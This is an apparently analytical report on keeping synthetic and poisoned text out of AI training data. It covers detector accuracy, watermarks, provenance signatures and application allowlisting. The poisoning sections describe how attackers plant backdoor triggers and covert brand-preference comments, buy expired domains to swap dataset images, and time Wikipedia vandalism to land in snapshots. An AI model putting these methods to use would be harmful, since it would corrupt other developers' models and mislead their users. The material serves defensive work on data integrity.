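Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, in the versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Each passage was about 500 words long and dated from before 2022, so it was almost certainly written without a chatbot. The leading models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from prompts of a few words and another 297 in imitation of the same authors.

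| Errors | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style imitations missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific style imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors missed 10–18% of the imitations overall, but 24–29% of the scientific ones and no more than 5% of the fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote, though that is a small sample. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned a verdict of "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

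The row for plain prompts is probably the most relevant to accidental contamination, because most people who post chatbot text have no reason to ask for somebody else's style. The result for scientific text is still a concern for developers, who value such text highly.

Zero errors in 495 passages is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%. Web crawls are so large that the difference between 0.6% and 0.01% matters a great deal, and measuring it takes a much larger test. Visokay and colleagues ran one while checking their estimates of AI text on the web. They gave Pangram 4 a random sample of 20,100 pages from older crawls that served as a control, and it flagged two, or about 0.01%. The open detector they had used for the full sample flagged 1,593 of the same pages, or about one in thirteen, and Pangram found no AI writing in any of those. (Pew's rate for Open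 Pangram, on English pages only, was about 1%.) Pangram reports a similar rate for its own detector, according to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*: 0.0041%, or one page in 24,000, on a million English samples from FineWeb, a public training dataset made from web pages.

Error rates vary so much between detectors that a developer who picked the wrong one would lose hundreds of times as much good text. The best detector, Pangram, is expensive to use at scale because it charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues ran it on a sample. Pangram is weaker outside English, where it caught 71% of the machine-generated text in their benchmarks, compared with 36% for the open detector.

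Comparing detectors fairly is difficult because each maker picks its own threshold, the score above which the detector calls a text AI-written. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose starting from a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate the user will tolerate, such as 0.5%. The user adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that cap on known human text, then compares how much AI text the detectors miss. They tested this on 1,992 human passages, all written before 2020, and matching passages from each of four models. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram met a 0.5% cap without losing accuracy on AI text.

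Jabarian and Imas also tested a free classifier trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. On news articles, it scored the AI version above the human one less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Classifiers need regular updates to stay effective, like the antivirus lists that Ranum complained about. Jabarian and Imas don't expect their own results to hold for long, and they recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests.

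A low false-positive rate alone is weak evidence that a detector works, since a program that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Originality reliably recognised human work while other tools misjudged every text, but it notes that the result doesn't show how much AI text the good ones catch. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither made a mistake.

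Pangram warns in its model card for version 3.3 that its detector produces more false positives on human-written bullet-point lists, technical manuals, templated text and dense mathematics. Such text is common on the web, and a developer who wants a model to follow instructions or do mathematics would want to keep it.

All of these tests depend on text that is known to be human-written because it predates ChatGPT. Without such text, nobody could confidently measure a detector's false-positive rate. As people's writing changes, partly because of chatbots, a rate measured on prose from 2019 will be less reliable for prose from 2029.

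### Text that people and chatbots wrote together

Detectors disagree most about human writing that a chatbot has edited. The 2026 paper *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested detectors on scientific abstracts from 2013–15 that a language model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the edited versions. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions.

Other tests gave different figures. *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a detector for mathematical writing, compares several tools on edited text. On one test set, the best trained classifier caught 59% of the AI-edited passages, while two statistical detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 3% and 1%. On another, the same classifier caught 65% of passages with major AI polishing but only 13% of those with minor polishing. "Light" editing evidently covers a wide range, and may mean correcting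 commas in one experiment and rephrasing every sentence in another.

Student essays are also hard to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays submitted before ChatGPT came out. Very few were labeled "AI", but GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a researcher's test of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use, on 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text. The results suggested that Turnitin overstates minor use of AI and may undercount heavy use.

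A university wants to know whether a student broke a rule, while a developer wants to know whether an article will make a model worse, and the answers may differ for the same article. If a gardener asks a chatbot to fix the punctuation in her article, her facts and nearly all her words survive. If she asks it to rewrite the article, her facts may survive while her phrasing disappears, which is a loss to a developer worried about language becoming less varied. If a detector flags both versions, the developer can't tell from the flag which kind of edit was made.

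A single combined score can hide whether AI edited a text or generated it. According to eesel AI, Pangram's AI-assistance score is the probability that a text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that a chatbot certainly edited an article, or that the article is equally likely to be all human or all machine. A developer who wants to keep edited articles and drop generated ones has to use the separate probabilities.

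### Using a detector on training data

Most accuracy tests measure only whether a detector classifies text correctly. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether a detector improves the model trained afterwards. They repeatedly trained small language models on an unlabeled mixture of Wikipedia articles and text produced by the previous generation of models.

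Instead of deleting suspicious items, they made them less likely to be drawn. If q is the detector's estimate that an item is synthetic, the item's weight is:

weight = (1 − q)^b ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all items)

An item at q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one at q = 0.9 when b = 1, and 81 times as likely when b = 2. A human article that the detector misjudges still has some chance of being drawn, whereas a cut-off could exclude it entirely. No item could appear more than ten times, so that a few items would not dominate the sample.

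The final version of Drayson and colleagues' paper reports results for four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained over nine generations on an equal mixture of human and synthetic text. The models trained without weighting got steadily worse, and the weighted ones did not. By the end, the weighted models' perplexity on unseen human text was 1.5% to 26% lower than that of the unweighted models, which means they predicted human writing better.

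Their detector was no better than many others. It was right 95% of the time on the kinds of text it had trained on, but 86% of the time on GPT-4 text about unfamiliar subjects, and it had not trained on any GPT-4 text. Preventing model collapse doesn't seem to require near-perfect detection, which fits the earlier finding that accidental contamination does harm in proportion to its share of the data.

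Without weighting, the experiment's synthetic text became less like human writing with each generation, which made it easier to detect than text from the best current chatbots. Drayson and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models rather than training any from scratch.

The weighted models even did better than models trained on the human text alone, which is all a perfect detector would have kept. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the weighted method drew one and a half times as many items as the whole pool contained, so those models probably trained for longer, which may explain some of the gain.

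*SynthSentry* scores whole collections of text rather than single documents, so errors on individual documents partly cancel out. Myakala and colleagues measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly the frequency of rare phrases drops off, and how much several small language models differ in their estimates of how predictable the text is. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the collection and a reference sample of old human text. This distance extends the idea of counting standard deviations from the mean to several measurements, and it adjusts for correlations between them so that the same oddity isn't counted twice.

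The published tests are tiny. Myakala and colleagues used collections of 20 documents, with crude, repetitive templates standing in for synthetic text. The combined score ranked the collections by how contaminated they were, but a vocabulary measure alone ranked them slightly better. The usual way of setting the threshold flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic collections, against a target of 5%. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of clean text reduced this to about 4%.

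They then tested whether pruning helps. They mixed documents stating eight invented facts into a collection that was 70% contaminated, removed the most suspicious parts, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. The model learned nearly all the facts even without pruning, so contamination had done no harm that pruning could repair. When they pruned 75% of the collection, recall fell because they were deleting documents that contained the facts. The experiment was too easy to show whether screening helps in general, but it illustrates the harm of removing more than the contaminated share, which a developer with a real crawl doesn't know.

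Detection also takes a lot of computing time. Running the three small models on one processor core took between 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Graphics chips would cut that time greatly, but large models train on trillions of tokens. Myakala and colleagues suggest starting with word counts, which take little computation, and running the models only on borderline material.

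*SynthSentry* also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive it, which restricts it to accidental contamination.

### Text watermarks in 2026

Text watermarks moved from research into ordinary products in 2026, mainly because of European marking rules. Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, after a test on live Gemini traffic found no significant difference in users' ratings. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. It has since extended the watermark to older models, including Claude Opus 3, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

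OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In October, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system, textGrain, marks the output of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, and that business customers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in anywhere.

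The published accuracy of text watermarking is modest. With a target of 1% false positives, OpenAI's checker catches about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words), but only 17% after a quarter of the words change, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. In a scheme like Anthropic's, each check also depends on the preceding words, so changing one word spoils several checks. Pangram performs better without any help from the model's maker, but the passages in Epoch AI's test were more than twice as long, and watermarks become much more reliable with length.

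Watermarks are harder to detect in text that leaves a model few choices of wording, such as short passages, factual statements and most computer code. If a chatbot only proofreads an article, the watermark can survive only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. This is useful for a developer who wants to keep human writing, since the proofread article could still pass. But a novel that a person wrote in Estonian would carry a full watermark in a chatbot's English translation, because the chatbot chooses every word.

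Watermarking would have larger gaps even if the method worked perfectly. Checking for watermarks can't identify text from models that don't mark their output, or the chatbot text that people posted between late 2022 and the arrival of marking. Anthropic states that the lack of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Each company has its own key, so a developer who wanted to filter synthetic text out of a web crawl would need access to every company's checker. Anthropic's checker is in private preview. It is open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output, but rival AI developers who want to filter a crawl are not listed.

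Each company can at least search for its own watermark, since it already has the key. This may be the most useful application of watermarking to training data, because model collapse and subliminal learning make a company's own output among the riskiest synthetic text for it to train on.

### Why poison is harder to find

Some poisoned data is easy to spot. To teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, as Souly and colleagues did, an attacker has to supply documents containing gibberish. Perplexity scores could identify those documents, because random words are hard to predict.

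But an attacker with a different aim can use ordinary text. Graf and colleagues planted comments that gave a model a slight preference for one company over another. Suppose an attacker posts 500 comments claiming that one brand of running shoe outlasts a rival. Thousands of customers sincerely hold that opinion, and some have posted it in much the same words. The 500 comments are poison only because one person posted them all for a purpose, which a reader can't tell from any single comment.

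None of the three methods for recognising machine text helps here. If a person wrote the comments, there is no machine text to find. If a model wrote them, a detector may flag them along with millions of harmless product descriptions, and a developer who has decided to tolerate some synthetic text will let them through. Training a classifier to detect poison requires examples, and most of those available come from researchers' published attacks.

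The 2023 theorem fits poisoned comments much better than chatbot text, the case its supporters had in mind. AI companies were not trying to make their chatbots' writing match the distribution of human writing, so detectors could use the remaining differences. A poisoner may be trying to make planted comments match honest ones. If the two have the same distribution, the total variation distance between them is zero, and no detector that classifies comments one at a time can beat chance.

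Examining documents together helps only sometimes. A developer can look for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated sites, which might expose a backdoor's trigger, but new product names and song lyrics spread in the same way. A developer can also train a model on the data and test how it behaves, but this requires a training run and reveals a backdoor only if the tester happens to use the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' number lists would pass even a careful test of this kind. Whether they did harm depended on what else was in the dataset, so there was no correct label for a detector to assign from the lists alone.

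The evidence about detectors is also weaker for poison. To test a detector of AI text, researchers can collect old human writing and generate as much new machine text as they like. Nobody has a representative sample of real poisoning attacks, because successful attacks go unnoticed. Any detection rate for poison therefore applies only to attacks that the tester thought of. For the 500 shoe comments, the useful evidence would be which accounts posted them, from where and when, but most crawls save only the text.

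## How can the origin of data be proved?

Somebody has to record an item's origin when a person makes, publishes or copies it, because you can't tell the origin later from the text or picture alone. Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a flooded bridge online, a schoolteacher posts an essay about the flood, and an AI developer wants to know whether to trust each work. With current tools, the photographer can prove what kind of device took the picture and what editing programs did to it. The teacher can prove that her essay existed on a certain day and that she signed it, but she has no good way to prove that she composed it.

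### Hashes and dates

The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a code of 64 letters and digits, called a hash. Changing one comma in an essay produces a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 10^77 attempts. Anybody who recorded the essay's hash last year can therefore check that today's copy is identical, without having kept the original.

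Hash functions use no secret, so anyone can compute the hash of any file. If the teacher posts the hash beside her essay, an intruder who replaces the essay can replace the hash too. The verifier has to get the hash from somewhere the intruder can't change it.

To prove a date, the teacher can send the hash to a time-stamping authority, a service that adds the current time and signs both. The authority never sees the essay. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets the standard for Content Credentials, calls this "proof of existence". If a verifier finds that the authority's signature is valid and the hashes match, the text is at least as old as the time-stamp. It may be much older, since the teacher could time-stamp a Victorian sermon tomorrow. A 2021 time-stamp is still enough for a developer who wants writing from before ChatGPT, because nobody can get a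 genuine one now.

To date a page without an old time-stamp, the developer has to rely on an archive's own record of when it saved the page. An archive that hashes and time-stamps its old holdings today can prove from now on that nobody alters them, but not that nobody altered them between 2021 and today.

### When the page behind an address changes

The maintainers of many image datasets publish only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the pictures separately. This saves the maintainers storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. The index is in effect an allowlist of addresses, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an address doesn't guarantee which picture a user will download. People lease domain names, and when someone stops paying, anybody can take over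 the name and serve a different picture from an address that the maintainer approved years earlier.

The team calculated that, for no more than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 40,000. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

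To test whether people still downloaded old datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M. They left the captions unchanged because a real attacker couldn't alter them. The attack made the trained model misclassify the target image as intended 60% of the time.

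They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In the one dataset for which they had the original pictures, only one domain looked suspicious, and it belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

A second attack works on Wikipedia and requires no purchase. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month and process the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise it just beforehand. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but it stays in the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from records of past edits that this method could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, and up to 25% in some other languages. They expected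 bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

### What a hash check costs

Hashes prevent an attacker who buys an expired domain from getting new pictures into a user's dataset. The maintainer adds the SHA-256 hash of each picture to the index, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match.

The software also discards images that have changed for innocent reasons. Websites often compress, resize and crop their images, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images that they had first downloaded in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. If nearly all the changes were harmless, the check had a coverage of about 38%. It would have discarded the other 1.8 million images, although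 as far as anyone could tell, the attack it was meant to stop had never happened to that dataset.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep many more pictures. But Carlini and colleagues rejected it because an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match a perceptual hash. A developer with the right to keep a private copy of every picture can avoid most of the loss by downloading each one once and hashing that copy.

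Hashes also do nothing unless software checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began publishing hashes of their images, and the team added a hash check to the most widely used download tool.

A user who checks the hashes still has to trust the index. An attacker who broke into the maintainer's computer could send one user a poisoned index with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of what each index contains, so users can confirm that they all received the same index.

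A hash can't reveal vandalism in a Wikipedia snapshot, because the snapshot is the original and its hash would match whatever vandalism it contained. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them, because moderators take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Both remedies rely on giving people time to recognise bad edits, so authentication has to wait until detection is finished.

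### Signatures and certificate chains

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not who made it. To show who made a picture, the photographer uses a private key, which she keeps secret, to compute a signature from the picture's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this picture.

The public key is a long number, so the verifier still doesn't know whose it is. A certificate authority checks who the photographer is and signs a certificate linking her name to her public key. A higher authority has signed the certificate authority's certificate, and the chain continues up to a root certificate on a list that the verifier already has. The verifier's software follows the chain from the picture to the root and rejects the picture if any link fails. Whoever maintains this allowlist of root certificates decides whose signatures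 the software accepts. Web browsers use the same system to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank.

Certificates expire, and authorities revoke them when someone steals a key, so the verifier also has to know whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Under the C2PA standard (C2PA, 2025), a picture signed in 2026 remains verifiable after the certificate expires if the signer attached a trusted time-stamp; otherwise, the record becomes invalid on expiry. The signer can also attach a statement from the certificate authority that it had not revoked the certificate when the picture was signed.

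A valid chain therefore establishes a known source and unaltered content, but not who composed the work.

### The photograph, from camera to viewer

Content Credentials combine hashes, signatures and certificates into one record that travels inside the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the technical specification, uses a photograph as its example. For the flooded bridge, the process might go like this:

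1. The photographer presses the shutter. The camera puts together several statements, called assertions, such as the camera model, the location and a hash of the image. It lists them in a "claim", signs the claim, and stores the whole record in the picture file.
2. She crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. Cropping changes the hash, so the camera's record no longer fits the file. The program keeps that record as part of the picture's history, adds a statement that it cropped the picture, computes a new hash, and signs the new record with its own key.
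3. A newspaper publishes the picture, and its software may add another signed record.
4. A developer's crawler downloads it. The crawler's software checks the latest signature, the certificate chain, the time-stamp and any revocation, then compares the hash with the picture and reads the history.

The signatures in the first two steps belong to the camera and the editing program, so the photographer's name need not appear. She can add it with an *Identity Assertion*, a separate signature by a named person or organisation. A verifier can judge this signature independently of the device's.

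A signature from a camera is only as trustworthy as the camera's protection of its signing key. C2PA therefore runs a conformance programme for cameras, software and certificate authorities, and keeps its own trust list instead of using the one browsers rely on. Each certificate records a security level, based on evidence about the product's design and its condition when the authority issued the certificate.

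OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, lists four possible verdicts: "trusted", "valid", "invalid" and "not present". A trusted record is intact and its signer's certificate leads back to the trust list, while a valid one is intact but its signer isn't on the list. Under default-deny, the developer would accept only trusted records, but the software must still read what they contain, because a trusted record may be excellent evidence that a picture is synthetic. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its generated images since 2024, so a developer who admitted every picture with a trusted signature would also admit these images.

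Many pictures lose their provenance records before they reach the viewer. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI adds an invisible watermark to its images partly for this reason. C2PA's standard also lets a publisher keep the record in an online repository. Software can then recover a lost record by looking it up from a watermark or from a fingerprint computed from the picture. A fingerprint also matches near-duplicates, so it is weaker evidence that the picture is unaltered than a hash is.

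Even a complete record doesn't prove that there was a flood. The photographer could have pointed her camera at a screen showing a generated picture, and the camera would have signed the result as usual. But she would still have needed a certified camera and a good enough screen, and the recorded location would have had to fit the story.

### Signed datasets and models

Developers usually handle data in bulk, and one signature can cover a whole dataset. The curator computes a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes. OpenSSF Model Signing, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, does the same for the many large files that make up a trained model. It can use Sigstore, a free signing service, so developers don't have to guard a private key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and records the signature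 in a public log. A verifier can then check which account signed the model and whether the files have changed since.

A signature on a finished dataset doesn't show how the curator made it. For software, a build attestation provides this information. Google described its internal version in 2024. Programmers submit source code, and an isolated system that they can't tamper with turns it into a working program. That system signs a certificate listing the source code and other components it used, all the settings, and the hash of the finished program. Before the program can run on Google's main computing system, other software checks the certificate against a policy and blocks the program if it doesn't comply. Google turned the main ideas into an open specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts).

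A similar attestation for a dataset could list the hashes of the raw crawl files, the version and settings of the filtering program, and the hash of the filtered dataset. If an employee quietly added 250 documents after the filtering, the dataset's hash would no longer match the one in the attestation. If somebody later found poison in one crawl file, the developer could look up every dataset and model that used that file.

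Neither benefit extends to bad data that was already in the crawl. Google has a similar problem with open-source code. Most of its own code needs approval from a second engineer, but Google acknowledges that changes by outside programmers often don't get the same review before it imports them. All the data in a web crawl comes from outsiders. Google also makes exceptions for high-frequency data analysis and constantly changing machine-learning code, because human review before each use doesn't suit them.

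### The essay

The teacher first needs somewhere to put a signed record. Plain text consists only of its characters, so it has no separate room for extra information as a picture file does. C2PA uses 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write the record into the text without changing how it looks. The record survives copying and pasting.

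In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this method breaks the rules for using those characters. Unicode has abandoned several earlier attempts to hide information in text because invisible characters can interfere with searching and display. They concede that C2PA designed its method to avoid most of that trouble. They suspect that the EU's AI Act prompted the haste, since it requires AI companies to mark generated text and makes no exception for plain text. According to the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible, and web pages and source code have their own methods.

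Before training, developers usually strip web pages down to plain text and tidy up the spacing and punctuation. This can delete the invisible characters or change the hash, so the software has to verify the record before cleaning and store the verification result separately.

Even if the essay arrives with a valid signature from the teacher, the developer doesn't know who composed it. A camera can sign a picture as it captures light from the scene, but a word processor receives keystrokes, which are the same whether the teacher is composing a sentence or retyping one from a chatbot. Personhood credentials are meant to prove that her account belongs to a real person, but that wouldn't show who composed the essay either, because a real person can retype a chatbot's answer.

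One response is to record how the essay developed. Condrey (2026), in *Proof of Process*, a proposal for an internet standard, describes software that would save a checkpoint at intervals while the teacher writes. Each checkpoint contains:

- a hash of the essay so far
- the number of characters she has added and deleted since the last checkpoint
- a summary of her typing rhythm, without the letters she typed
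- the result of a long calculation that a computer can only do one step at a time
- the hash of the previous checkpoint

Because each checkpoint includes the previous one's hash, changing an early checkpoint invalidates all the later ones. The slow calculation, known as a verifiable delay function, proves that a minimum amount of time passed between checkpoints. Extra computers don't shorten it, so a forger can't produce three weeks of history in an afternoon. The finished record goes to a verifier, such as a university or publisher. The verifier's software checks the chain without needing to see the essay, then signs a report with a confidence score and a list of caveats.

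According to Condrey, the record itself establishes the order of the drafts and the minimum time between them. Showing whether the teacher typed a paragraph or pasted it in depends on trusting the software on her own computer. The proposal doesn't try to identify the author or determine whether AI wrote the text, and it aims to make forgery difficult rather than impossible. Condrey works for a company called WritersLogic. The March 2026 version, *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)*, is an individual, experimental submission, not an agreed standard.

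Forgery may not take much effort. At 40 words a minute, the teacher could retype a 1,000-word chatbot essay in 25 minutes. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) examined 34 sessions in which people retyped model-written essays. All 34 passed a timing check for human typing, as they should have, since people had done the typing.

A stricter check could look for the pauses people make while thinking. But in that data, average timing differed by only 0.14 standard deviations between composing and retyping. If both kinds of timing follow bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off would classify about 53% of sessions correctly, little better than chance. A determined teacher could also pause now and then, or change a few sentences while retyping.

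Writing records could still help against synthetic text in bulk. A spammer would need more than 400,000 hours of typing to give a million such essays plausible histories, so few would bother. This assumes that software can't imitate human timing, and the same paper also studies forged timing. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents of that length could retype them all in about 104 hours, or less than three working weeks. An attacker could also write the documents from scratch, which would produce genuine records.

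The best evidence that a person wrote the teacher's essay is still either an old date or a witness. An essay she writes this year can't have an old date, so someone the developer trusts would have to watch her write it, as schools do in exams. No one will do that for most of what people publish online.

### What security agencies recommend

In May 2025, NSA and its partners published joint guidance that recommends using most of these mechanisms together. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which is addressed to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations often know where their data comes from, so the advice suits them well.

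NSA and its partners want the original datasets to be signed, and they want anyone who later revises one to sign the change. The signatures should resist attack by future quantum computers, which is sensible because the records may have to remain convincing for decades. Organisations should keep each dataset's history in a signed database where users can add entries but can't alter existing ones undetected, so even a resized image goes in as a new entry. Before each training run, software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

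For datasets that are indexes of web addresses, the guidance adopts the hash defence from Carlini and colleagues. It also advises curators to download the data again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

One of the guidance's recommendations is to add more clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may not help and can even backfire.

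NSA and its partners acknowledge that the signing and hashing in their guidance do not solve the problem of web crawls. A crawl has no trusted original to compute a hash from, and a page can change completely between visits for legitimate reasons. They suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant the pair on many sites. But the rule also favours whatever people copy most, including popular synthetic images, and a similar rule for text would exclude the teacher's essay, which appears only on her own site.

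According to the guidance, organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets properly should avoid them until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. A hospital or a power company can follow that advice when it trains a small model on its own records, but the developer of a large language model would have to give up most of its training text.

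## What has default-deny cost the organisations that tried it?

Organisations have applied default-deny to their computers for more than ten years through application allowlisting (also called application control), which lets a computer run only approved programs. It is the closest long-running precedent for training AI only on approved data. Allowlisting has worked best where people run the same few programs every day. Elsewhere, organisations have had to automate most of the list and let staff approve many of the exceptions themselves.

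### What a rule can check

Suppose a clinic wants its reception computers to run a single program, which books appointments. The allowlist needs some way to tell that program from every other file. In their guide for NIST, Sedgewick and colleagues compare five attributes that a rule can check:

| Attribute | What could still get through | When the list needs updating |
|---|---|---|
| Folder (path) | Anything that someone manages to save in that folder | Rarely, because new versions go in the same folder |
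| File name | A malicious file with the same name | Rarely |
| File size | A malicious file of the same length | Whenever a new version differs in size |
| Publisher's signature | The publisher's other programs, and old versions with known flaws | When the clinic adds a publisher or a publisher changes its key |
| Hash | Old versions with known flaws, until someone removes their hashes | At every new version |

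Stronger checks tend to need more upkeep. A folder rule can stay the same for years, but Sedgewick and colleagues call it very weak unless only administrators can add or change files in the folder. With a hash rule, somebody has to add a new hash after every update to the booking program, or the receptionists may be unable to book anyone in.

A signature rule needs less work because it covers everything the publisher signs, but that becomes a problem if the clinic wants a company's booking program and not its file-sharing tool. Many publishers also didn't sign their files when the guide came out in 2015. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a combination of signatures and hashes the most accurate. Someone checks the signature on each update to confirm that it is genuine, then adds its hash to the list, which they warn can be a significant burden.

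NSA's *Why use Application Whitelisting*, a leaflet for administrators of older Windows networks, recommended folder rules, accepting less accuracy because most updates would then need no change to the list. It recommended these rules only if users could not modify the approved files. One disadvantage it listed was that allowlisting would annoy users who could no longer download and run whatever they liked.

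Most allowlisting products also let an administrator name a trusted updater, such as the program that installs security fixes. Any file it installs goes on the list automatically. This removes most of the delay, but a compromised updater can then add malicious files to the list.

### Testing, staffing and stable workloads

Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend starting in monitoring mode, in which every program still runs but the software logs those that aren't on the allowlist. An organisation can then see what it would have blocked before it disrupts anyone's work. They want the trial to include software updates. If staff would have to switch the allowlist off to install a security update, the product may be unsuitable.

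An organisation can get its first list from software vendors or by scanning a computer that already has the approved programs on it. According to the guide, this computer must be clean, meaning that no ordinary user has ever worked on it. Otherwise, the scan might add malware to the approved list. A developer who built a list of good websites from those already in a crawl would run the same risk.

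Sedgewick and colleagues tell organisations to expect to need dedicated staff to maintain the list, as they would for antivirus or intrusion detection systems, but don't estimate how many. They argue that a system that takes more maintenance can still cost less in the long run if it prevents more incidents, because incidents are expensive to clean up.

Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how the computers are used. The guide considers allowlisting more practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work every day, such as public kiosks that run only a web browser. It strongly recommends allowlisting for machines at high risk of attack, where security matters more than convenience. It calls allowlisting generally infeasible for home and small-office computers, which nobody manages centrally. For ordinary company computers, which fall between these cases, it advises a risk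 assessment.

### What happened when Australia required it

Australia has published several years of figures on how government bodies fared under a requirement to use application control. It is one of the Essential Eight, a list of security measures maintained by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. ASD grades each body from Maturity Level 0 to 3 on every measure. Since July 2022, government policy has required about a hundred central bodies, such as departments, to reach at least Level 2 on all eight.

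According to Microsoft's guidance on the Essential Eight, application control must cover staff workstations at Level 1. Level 2 adds internet-facing servers, and Level 3 adds the remaining servers. At every level, the rules must cover scripts, installers and software libraries as well as ordinary programs.

ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), a report to Parliament, gives the share of government bodies at Level 2 or above. These are four of its results:

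| Measure | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restricting Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| All eight measures | 25% | 15% | 22% |

ASD made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023, so the fall in 2023–24 doesn't mean that a fifth of these bodies gave up on allowlisting. ASD (2023) explained that attackers were increasingly misusing legitimate tools already on their victims' computers. Level 2 therefore began to require Microsoft's recommended blocklist and a yearly review of the allowlist's rules. Both had been required only at Level 3, so a department could have dropped below Level 2 without changing its allowlist.

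The change does give some evidence about upkeep, though, because bodies that lost their Level 2 rating had either not been reviewing their rules every year or not been using the blocklist. It also means Australia's standard for default-deny now includes a denylist.

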